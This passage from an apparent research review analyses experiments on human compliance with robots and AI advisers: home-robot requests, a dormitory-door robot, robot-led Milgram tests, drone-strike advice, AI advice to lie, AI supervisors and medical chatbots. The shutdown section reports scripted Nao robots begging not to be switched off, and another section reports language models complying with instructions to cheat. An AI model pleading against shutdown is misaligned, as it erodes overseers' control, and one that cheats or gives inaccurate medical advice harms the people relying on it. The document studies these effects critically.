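The University of Hertfordshire press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* gives the overall following rate as 89.4% of participants. No whole number of people out of 40 gives that percentage, but 143 out of 160 does, so it must be the share of all requests that people carried out. That leaves 17 refusals, and even if all of them concerned the same request, 23 of the 40 visitors would still have carried it out, so more than half complied with each request.

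Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, write that nobody in the experiment breached digital privacy. That cannot be right, because the overall rate could not have exceeded 75% if all 40 people had refused to log in.

Visitors who had the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as likely to do what it asked. The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, since it had only 40 participants and nearly all complied with most requests. It's also unclear how much the faults should have mattered, because a robot driving the wrong way is little evidence of whether its owner wants the letters thrown out. One participant explained that "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately", which is trust in the people who programmed the robot as much as in the robot itself.

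### Acts that cannot be undone

Salem and colleagues found that people were significantly less willing to carry out a request if they could not undo its effects. Pouring orange juice into soil, for example, is irreversible, unlike picking up a laptop from a table. So people paid some attention to consequences, even though they refused only about one request in nine.

The requests differed in how much sense they made as well as in whether they could be undone. Looking up a recipe before lunch is reasonable, but there is no good reason to water a plant with juice, so people may have balked at the pointless requests more than the permanent ones. The robot also made its strangest requests first. By the time it offered the password, most visitors had already done as it asked at least twice, and they may have found it awkward to start objecting.

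People can also misjudge what is reversible. Logging out of a friend's account doesn't undo having read their private messages, but logging in looks harmless because the visitor can log out again. If people decide how careful to be by how permanent an action seems, they may be least careful with requests for access or information, where the damage is hard to see.

*Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a student project by Kannan, Yu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, partly repeated the experiment. Their robot pointed to where participants should put kitchen items, sometimes wrongly. Participants hesitated to throw a full container of dish soap in the trash, and those with a faultier robot often looked to the researchers for confirmation of risky actions. The sample was too small for reliable comparisons, but those glances suggest that participants were also thinking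 about what the researchers wanted.

### Complying because it is an experiment

The main objection to these results is the demand effect. The friend in the Hertfordshire house did not exist, and researchers had arranged the letters on the table. A visitor who realized this could reasonably conclude that throwing the letters away was part of the study and would hurt nobody.

In the follow-up paper *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem and colleagues analysed the visitors' written explanations of their actions. Of the 40 visitors, 26 (65%) described following instructions without question, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Eight (20%) mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally act this way, and six (15%) expressed regret. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

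If the eight people who cited the experiment had carried out all four requests but would have refused them all in a real house, the compliance rate would drop from 143 of 160 requests to 111, or 69%. The demand effects that people admitted to therefore cannot explain most of the compliance.

However, eight is a minimum, because the researchers did not ask people directly whether the experiment had influenced them. It could also have influenced the 26 people who gave autopilot answers. Someone who said "I felt that I had to follow the robot's instructions" could have been deferring to the robot or trying to be a good research participant. Some visitors regarded the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, so they may have felt they were obeying a person. Others said they had been so absorbed by the novelty that they would have done anything the robot asked. A few compared the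 situation to Milgram's obedience experiments.

The regrets are better evidence that some people took the situation seriously, though only six people expressed any. One visitor wrote, "I feel really bad. I should not have done it." Someone who was just playing along would have had little to feel bad about.

Some of what looks like a demand effect might also occur outside the laboratory. An employee who receives an odd request from a company system may assume that someone responsible has approved it, much as the visitors assumed that the researchers had. The visitors were right, because the researchers had planned every request, but the employee could be wrong.

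A better experiment would present the request during people's ordinary work, without warning, and put something they cared about at risk. Participants would need to know what the system was for to recognise the request as out of place. Some should receive the same request from a colleague, to show how much it matters that the request comes from a machine. The researchers should also vary the order of the requests and ask everyone afterwards whether they had suspected a test.

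Salem and colleagues explain that this is difficult because an ethics board is unlikely to approve a study with real danger, and people who know that a university is running a study tend to assume they are safe. They suggest observing people for longer periods in their own homes. They also think studying people who don't know they are in an experiment could be valuable, but doubt that a board would allow it.

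### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. In March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, outside two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors warned against admitting strangers, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents. After each encounter, they interviewed the people involved and asked whether they agreed to be included in the study.

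In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of an invented delivery company and said it was making a delivery.

| | Plain robot let in | Delivery robot let in |
|---|---|---|
| People on their own | 3 of 16 (19%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Groups | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Demand effects are unlikely to explain why 16 of 21 people let in the delivery robot. But few people on their own helped the plain robot, and many said they could not tell what it was for. Only 16 people met the plain robot alone, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%, but the result suggests that a robot's request alone is not enough. In a laboratory, people can assume that a request is part of the experiment, which may be one reason compliance in the Hertfordshire house was so high. The requests were too different to compare directly.

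Caution may not explain all the refusals at the door. Only 4 of 10 people on their own helped the plain robot when it was inside and asked to be let out, although letting it out posed much less of a security risk. Some people probably ignored the robot because it had nothing to do with them. Admitting the delivery robot was also less strange than throwing away a friend's letters, since deliveries have to get into buildings. Booth and colleagues counted every admission as overtrust, which is fair under the dormitory's rules but stricter than many residents would be.

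According to *automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, Booth was troubled that only one person had considered whether the robot was authorised to enter. Booth and colleagues describe a member of one group who asked the robot whether it had a card for the door. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

Suspicion did not reliably lead to refusal either. In 15 of the 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they had helped it. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger. But the interviews may have exaggerated the pattern. Researchers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns they had, which invited them to think of some, but asked those who had refused only why.

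### Private information and improper requests

Other experiments have tested requests that people would normally resist. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes a 2018 study by Aroyo and colleagues in which a robot resembling a famous person gave participants unethical instructions. Most participants hesitated, apparently because they recognised the instructions as inappropriate, but then obeyed. In a 2010 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, a robot persuaded people to undress for a fake medical examination.

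People may be more willing to give some kinds of private information to a machine than to a person. Őrsi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of online customer service by Sundar and Kim, who found that people were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human agent, especially if they thought machines were more secure and trustworthy. But customer service often has a legitimate reason to ask for card details, so the study doesn't show that people would give them to a system with no reason to ask.

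A physical body may make a robot more persuasive. Booth and colleagues cite Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), who found that people considered a robot more trustworthy when it was in the room than when it was on a screen. Results from robot studies may therefore overstate how readily people would follow the same request in a chat window.

### A robot that asks to stay on

The robot's request conflicted only with general warnings the dormitory residents had received about strangers. Studies of switching off a robot can test a more direct conflict, in which a researcher tells someone to do one thing and the robot asks for the opposite.

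In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week and play a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A researcher then announced over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot begged a randomly chosen half of the participants not to and said it was scared that it would stay dark.

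Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. When the researchers asked these 14 people why, eight said they felt sorry for the robot and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, which was a reasonable answer, since leaving the robot on did not mean disobeying anyone.

Őrsi and colleagues instead explicitly told 106 students to guide a Nao robot through a simple task and turn it off at the end. As each student was about to turn it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The researchers report that 35 students (33%) complied.

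| Experiment | What the person had heard from the researcher | Robot's plea | Did not switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | No | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | Yes | 13 of 43 (30%) |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off when you finish | Yes | 35 of 106 (33%) |

The 33% overstates how many students defied the instruction. It appears to include those who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they did not know what to do. After the experimenter assured them that switching the robot off would not harm it, they switched it off. Asking the person who gave the original instruction is a sensible response to a conflicting request, and in many workplaces the right one. A study of whether people obey a machine over a human should count those who ask separately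 from those who leave the robot on.

Őrsi and colleagues expected the robot to have more influence as an equal partner than as a subordinate. Some students took turns with the robot, each approving or forbidding the other's moves, while others supervised it and a third group only talked to it. The shares who did not switch it off were 34% among partners, 29% among supervisors and 36% among those who only talked to it, which are not significantly different. Supervisors who rejected the plea did so faster, and those who accepted it took longer. Being in charge seems to have made refusing easier, but it did not detectably change how many people refused.

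Students who felt more tension about the plea, or less comfortable with the robot in general, were less likely to switch it off. Each extra point on the seven-point tension scale was associated with about 31% lower odds of switching it off. These uneasy students may have frozen, or they may have obeyed because the robot seemed afraid, and the experiment cannot show which. The scale also included questions about how unsure students had been and how hard it was to choose between the robot and the experimenter, so anyone who hesitated would score highly on those questions, whatever the reason.

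Horstmann and colleagues found that people paused longer when a robot's plea to stay on was more surprising. Those who switched it off anyway took 14.4 seconds on average if the robot had been businesslike until then, and 6.2 seconds if it had chatted about its own likes and experiences. But the robot's earlier manner had no significant effect on how many people left it on.

Similar proportions of people left the robot on in the two experiments, so the students' explicit instruction does not seem to have weakened the plea much. This comparison is rough because the experiments took place in different countries and the researchers counted responses differently. In an earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, which both papers describe, everyone switched off a robot when told to, even though they believed this would erase its memory and personality. They took about three times as long when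 the robot had been intelligent and agreeable.

A simple demand effect explains this result less convincingly than the one from the Hertfordshire house, because the experimenter had openly asked students to turn the robot off. Students could still have guessed that the experimenter had scripted the plea and wanted to see how they would react. Going along with the plea also had little consequence, since they could turn the robot off a minute later, whereas someone who poured juice into a plant could not undo it. The results are therefore weak evidence that people would set aside an instruction when doing so could cause lasting harm.

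The reasons people gave Horstmann and colleagues also differ from those in most research on automation bias. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had accepted a machine's report about the engine. Most of the people who left the robot on felt sorry for it or did not want to go against its wishes, and neither reason requires believing that the robot knew better. Training people to check a system's accuracy would do little to prepare them for such an appeal.

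## Recommendations that would harm other people or break rules

Leaving a robot switched on hurts nobody, but researchers have also tested recommendations to give a stranger electric shocks, fire a missile, lie for money or cut a single parent's pay. People who cannot check an adviser's facts may still recognise that its recommendation is morally wrong. These experiments help to show whether moral objections stop people from following a recommendation when doubts about the facts do not.

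### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, supposedly to study learning. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the strongest shock, according to the British Psychological Society.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used a shortened procedure to compare obedience to a professor with obedience to a humanoid robot. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, researchers may now repeat Milgram's experiment only up to a supposed 150-volt shock, so volunteers had ten buttons to press. The researchers screened out people who might know Milgram's work. In each group, 18 of 20 volunteers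 (90%) pressed all ten buttons. Two refused the robot at the eighth button, and two refused the professor, one at the seventh and one at the ninth.

Most people will evidently go this far on a robot's orders, but the experiment can't establish that they obey a robot as readily as a person. With 20 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 21 percentage points either way. Since 18 people obeyed the professor, the difference would have been significant on a standard test only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. Obedience was also close to the maximum in both groups, so neither authority could have done much better.

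The volunteers may have been obeying the university more than the robot, which was running an experiment in the university's name. The experiment had no comparison group with a robot that lacked an official role. At the Harvard dormitories, few people who were alone let in the plain robot, which had no apparent role. There may also have been a demand effect in the experiment if some volunteers guessed that nobody was getting hurt.

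### Dull work for a robot boss

Some of the same researchers later tested obedience in a task with no victim. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), people changed the extensions of computer files, one after another, under a robot or a human supervisor. If someone paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue. The obedience rate was 63% with the robot and 75% with the human.

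SWPS University reports that people also changed fewer files for the robot (an average of 224, compared with 355 for the human) and took longer on each one (82 seconds, compared with 23). Time per file differed much more than output did, so a few very slow people probably raised the robot group's average time. The difference in obedience was larger in the 2013 Canadian experiment that introduced the task, where 46% of people obeyed a small humanoid robot and 86% obeyed a human.

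Nobody has a moral objection to renaming files, so these gaps suggest that robots have less authority than people. The shock experiment was small, so it may have missed such a gap. It also had only ten steps, which gave participants far fewer chances to give up than people renaming hundreds of files have.

### Simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. Participants saw eight photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy combatants or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire. Each person did this 12 times and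 never learned whether they had been right.

Participants had reason to take care. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) reports that they were first shown pictures of innocent civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. The robot also said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes, and it stressed that the final decision was theirs.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
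|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The university summarises this as a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%. That fall applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy across all trials would have been about 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

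A random adviser could push people's accuracy below 50% because it contradicted them regardless of whether they were right. If someone is right 65% of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random is right in only 35% of those disagreements, so people should have kept their own answers. However, online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and anyone who believed the robot was better had good reason to defer to it.

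Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. But the random robot disagreed on about 6 of 12 trials, and a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time on about 4, a difference few people would notice.

Participants showed some sign of moral caution. They were less likely to change their minds after first identifying a target as civilian than after identifying it as an enemy, so they were harder to persuade to fire than to hold fire. They still reversed most of their decisions overall.

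The robot only told people which symbol it had seen, though, and never recommended killing a civilian. Those who believed it thought they were firing at enemy combatants. Moral concern could make people want more certainty, but it gave them no way to know that the robot was wrong. The experiment is better evidence of how people handle factual doubt when lives are supposedly at stake than of whether they would carry out an order they knew to be wrong.

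### Advice to lie for money

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested advice that was more obviously improper. The researchers asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point they reported was worth 50 pence, and one participant in ten would receive the money. Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. Some of the texts came from other people and some from GPT-J, an open-source language model that the researchers had trained on the human texts.

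Honest reports would average 3.5. Participants who received no advice reported 3.98 on average, and those who read the AI's advice to lie reported 4.59. Leib and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 15%, but the average overstatement more than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09 points. Human advice to lie produced almost the same average, 4.58.

Most participants did not lie as much as they could have. Sixes should make up 16.7% of honest reports, but they made up 20.7% of reports without advice and 32.4% after the AI advised lying. If nobody concealed a real six, about 16% of participants who read the advice falsely claimed a six, compared with 4% of those who read none. Among advised participants who rolled a lower number, and so could have gained by claiming a six, that is roughly one in five. Some of the others presumably told smaller lies.

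These participants knew only that the text was equally likely to have come from a person or an AI. Others were told that an AI had written it, and they reported 4.61 on average, which was not detectably different. Disclosure would help only if people thought worse of the advice because it came from an AI, and here they apparently did not.

Advice to be honest did not detectably help either. Participants who read the AI's version reported 4.00, almost the same as those without advice. The estimate is imprecise, and a drop of up to about 0.28 points, which would have removed more than half of the overstatement, is plausible. Still, the results fit better with people welcoming permission to do something they were already tempted to do than with people taking their idea of right and wrong from whatever advice they read. In the second case, both kinds of advice should have changed what participants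 reported.

### Advice on a dilemma

Lying about a die roll is plainly dishonest, but other experiments used advice on questions about which thoughtful people disagree. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They then showed people one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger in front of it.

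Of those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger when it advised the sacrifice, and 25% approved when it advised against it. When the same texts were attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who had forgotten the advice were probably less influenced by it, so the effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller.

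Afterwards, 80% of the participants said they would have reached the same judgement without advice. This figure alone doesn't show that they were deceiving themselves. A 38-point gap between two equal groups can arise if the advice changed the minds of only 19% of people on average, which is close to the 20% who admitted that they might have judged differently. Participants' answers about what they would have decided on their own are better evidence. Among those advised by ChatGPT, these imagined judgements differed between the two groups about as much as the real ones, so people had not managed to discount the advice's influence.

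People might follow a chatbot's recommendation because they find its arguments convincing. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this by removing the arguments from some of the answers and leaving only the recommendation. Their analysis covered 1,269 people, who all judged the bridge dilemma.

| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
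|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcomed any way out of an uncomfortable choice. That is plausible, but people may also have followed a recommendation without arguments because they assumed there was a good reason for it, or because they had no firm view and took the first suggestion. Nobody judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment cannot show how many people already had a view.

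In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) reported two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice affected moral decisions about as much as an expert's did. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift, which is some of the more direct evidence that moral alarm helps people resist advice. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more open to advice from either source, but trust in AI did not predict who followed the advice. Both results fit the idea that people use advice to relieve doubt.

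Familiarity with an adviser does not seem to have much effect on whether people follow harmful recommendations. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then chose, on a five-step scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot, 20 then changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The typical answer moved from the second step to the middle of the scale, well short of sacrificing all the civilians.

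The assistant then recommended the opposite. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, including 16 who returned to their original answer. Such easily reversed judgements may not reflect a real change in moral outlook. The cadets may also have felt that a new recommendation called for a new answer. No comparison group answered three times without advice. As in the shock experiment, the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference between robot and human.

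Most of this evidence involves old models or fixed messages. The experiment on arguments was published in 2025 but run in May 2023, using answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT now recognises the trolley problem and no longer takes a side. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) also used an older model, GPT-4. Participants found GPT-4's answers to readers' dilemmas about as useful as those of the New York Times ethics columnist, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose. Advice of that quality could improve people's judgement, so following it isn't necessarily a mistake.

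### Unethical instructions from a supervisor

Unlike an adviser, a supervisor can punish refusal. In four online experiments with 1,701 people in total, researchers compared unethical instructions from AI and human supervisors. In the first three, participants played a human resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old. After they proposed a figure, the supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that a single parent would probably miss more work. The supervisor would also decide the participant's own promotion and pay.

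In the fourth experiment, which appeared to involve real money, participants recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner they believed was real. The supervisor told them to give only 8 cents, saying that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted.

The researchers measured adherence to the instruction in the same way as weight of advice.

| Experiment | AI supervisor | Human supervisor |
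|---|---|---|
| Pay cut | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Pay cut, two kinds of AI | 0.27 for both | 0.37 |
| Pay cut, two kinds of human | 0.27 | 0.42 and 0.26 |
| Partner's bonus | 0.29 | 0.40 |

People consistently gave more weight to an instruction from an ordinary human supervisor than to one from the AI. Based on the averages in the first experiment, someone who first proposed a $1,000 cut would end up cutting about $1,980 under the human and $1,760 under the AI. The AI's instruction would therefore still cost the employee about $760 more than the original proposal.

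Some people may have followed the instruction because they believed the prediction behind it. This is especially likely in the bonus experiment, where participants could earn extra money by matching the bonus to their partner's performance. Someone who lowered the bonus for this reason was treating a stereotype as evidence about their partner, as well as following the instruction.

The researchers suspected that people resist an AI supervisor because they think it has less of a mind, meaning less ability to plan and feel. The results for the two versions of the human supervisor support this. People gave a weight of 0.42 to the one described as thoughtful and empathetic, and 0.26 to the one described as weak in both respects. But describing the AI as able to experience emotions did not increase its influence, even though participants thought it had more of a mind.

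Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when its advice is ethical. They traced this to people worrying less about what an AI supervisor would think of them. An AI supervisor therefore seems to have less influence over both good and bad behaviour, so the results above should not be read as moral alarm about machines. This weaker influence also fits the results for dull work.

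### Authority, shared blame or an excuse

Authority can explain why a human boss has more influence than a robot or an AI. In the first pay-cut experiment, the gap was largest among people who said they generally obey their supervisors without question, which would make sense if they mainly obey human bosses this way. Fear of an awkward confrontation may also contribute, since confronting a machine is presumably less embarrassing. In a 2024 reinterpretation of Milgram's work, Russell and Künstler calculated that an average of 55% of volunteers completed the procedure in versions where stopping meant confronting the experimenter, compared with 11% in versions where it did not.

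Authority cannot explain the die-rolling results, because the advisers had no power over anyone. Power does not always make a robot more persuasive, either. In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, a robot was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than when it controlled participants' rewards and penalties.

People might also do something wrong because they feel the machine shares the blame. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, about 300 people read about a legal decision that involved a little, some or a lot of AI. As the AI's part grew, the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenarios with more AI also gave the human less control, which partly explains the shift. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they see it as having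 a mind. One of its scenarios encouraged this perception by naming the AI Tony and saying it liked to play the guitar.

These ratings come from people judging a case described to them, whereas Leib and colleagues asked people about a decision of their own. On a scale from 0 ("I am fully responsible") to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible), participants averaged 28 when they knew the adviser was an AI and 27 when they knew it was human. So they held themselves mostly responsible, and how much responsibility they assigned to the adviser did not predict what they reported.

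Participants' ratings of how justifiable and how common lying was did predict the rolls they reported. Accounting for all of these ratings together reduced the difference between advice to lie and advice to be honest from 0.59 points to 0.40. This suggests that the advice gave people an excuse to lie more than a way to share the blame. However, participants gave the ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have called lying justifiable because they had just done it. The experiment without arguments also supports the excuse explanation, since a recommendation can serve as an excuse without being persuasive.

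People also cheat more when they can avoid spelling out what they want. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) describes experiments in which people told a machine how to carry out a task that rewarded cheating. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, about 50% stayed honest when they gave the machine examples to learn from (supervised learning), compared with 12 to 16% when they could set it a broad goal.

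Other participants in the same project acted as the agents and received written instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, the language models overwhelmingly complied, including the later models GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though refusing cost them money. This is good evidence that openly dishonest requests can trigger moral resistance, but the requests came from people, so it is uncertain whether the same agents would have refused an AI. An AI's recommendation may also never mention cheating, and someone who would refuse to "report a false figure" might agree to "choose the figure that maximises the return".

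## Advice that could harm the person who follows it

People who ask a chatbot about their own health, money or relationships suffer much of the harm from bad advice themselves. That should make them more careful than someone who stands to lose ten cents on a film question. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in a University of Michigan article, 27% of requests for personal guidance concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money. Some people asked about medication doses or infant care, and some explained that they could not afford professional help. If they rejected good advice, they might have had no other advice to turn to.

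Researchers have rarely been able to watch what people do with advice that could harm them. Most have asked people what they would do, or asked them weeks later what they had done.

### Inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which also appeared in the journal NEJM AI, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four doctors judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. In the experiment most relevant to behaviour, 96 lay readers each saw ten questions with answers from either a doctor or the AI, without knowing which. They imagined being the patient and gave their reactions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

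| | Doctor's answer | AI answer, high accuracy | AI answer, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

Readers' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer, so they evidently saw little wrong with the inaccurate ones. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. Someone without medical training has no way to choose between the doctor's reply, which said no and described the usual treatment, and the AI's, which said surgery might help.

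However, an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three of the doctors marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes", so some of these answers may have contained nothing that any doctor called wrong. The readers were also about as inclined to look for more information as to follow the advice, and a patient who checks with a pharmacist first may never act on the mistake. None of the readers had the symptoms or stood to lose anything, so their ratings are better evidence that bad answers don't alarm people than of how many patients would act on them.

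### Deciding what to do about symptoms

Asking people to make a decision comes a little closer to measuring behaviour. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. A synthetic voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and they chose again. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

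The researchers had invented the cases and made sure that none of the options looked implausible, so participants had little reason to defend their first choice. Many also knew the researchers and may have wanted to be cooperative. When the AI agreed with participants, they became more confident. An AI that agrees could therefore harm a patient who wrongly believes that chest pain is indigestion, without making an unexpected recommendation.

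In a much larger trial at Oxford, people often failed to use correct advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to handle medical scenarios as if they were at home. Participants chose what to do on a five-step scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

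| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

People who didn't use a model chose a course of action about as well as those who did. They were better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting at least one right.

Part of the trouble was that users gave the models too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out something important. Even so, each model mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of its conversations. At most 34.5% of users then named one, so users can have named a relevant condition in at most about 53% of the conversations where the model had mentioned one.

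Users were bad at telling the AI's right advice from its wrong advice, rather than simply being suspicious of it. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This harms people both when they accept wrong advice and when they reject right advice. A model told one user with symptoms of bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room, and told another with almost the same symptoms to seek emergency care.

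Leaving a condition off a list is weaker evidence of rejection than refusing to go to hospital. Participants may have forgotten a suggestion or not thought it worth writing down, and they were in no danger themselves. The models also date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones. Bean and colleagues doubt that more knowledgeable models would automatically help, because participants failed to draw out much of the knowledge the models already contained. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models simulating patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Tests without people would therefore have understated the problem.

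Later work has mostly tested the advice itself. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and cites as one reason for concern that patients act on such advice regardless of its quality. The Oxford results don't support such a broad claim. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) adds that how often a model appears to fail depends partly on the test's format, so it is hard to tell from such tests how often real patients receive dangerous advice, let alone follow it.

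### Personal advice, three weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked people what they had done after talking to an AI (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The study had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while about one in nine, chosen at random, talked about a hobby. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

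Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose advice might have been to try a new board game. The hobby group's high figure suggests that people readily report following a chatbot's suggestions when these are easy or pleasant. Some people would have done the same without the chatbot, but the study can't show how many, because no group discussed a problem without receiving advice.

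Higher stakes did not clearly make people more cautious. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential the main advice was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people reported following even high-stakes advice. Among people who described their own problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

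Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the potential consequences. However, their estimate points to people following advice less often when the stakes are higher, and its margin of error only just includes zero. Only seven participants appear to have received advice in the highest-stakes category. The study therefore supports the view that people often act on fairly serious advice, but it provides little evidence about advice to stop a treatment or leave a marriage.

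People who rated the advice as more surprising were more likely to report following it. Surprising advice may be more useful, since someone who already sleeps eight hours a night has nothing to change when a chatbot recommends getting enough sleep. But the researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was. They had also removed anything that looked harmful, so people were probably only mildly surprised, by an idea that was new to them.

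A second model screened every reply and replaced those that seemed harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The clinicians, counsellors and career coaches who rated examples to train the filter showed only slight to fair agreement on how harmful a piece of advice was, so ordinary users are unlikely to spot harmful advice reliably.

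Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about a hobby, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who reported following the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, so following advice about a problem brought no special benefit. In each group, between 6 and 8% of people developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold. These results are reassuring about a single filtered conversation, but they can't rule out rare harm or harm from months of use.

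### Advice that people want to hear

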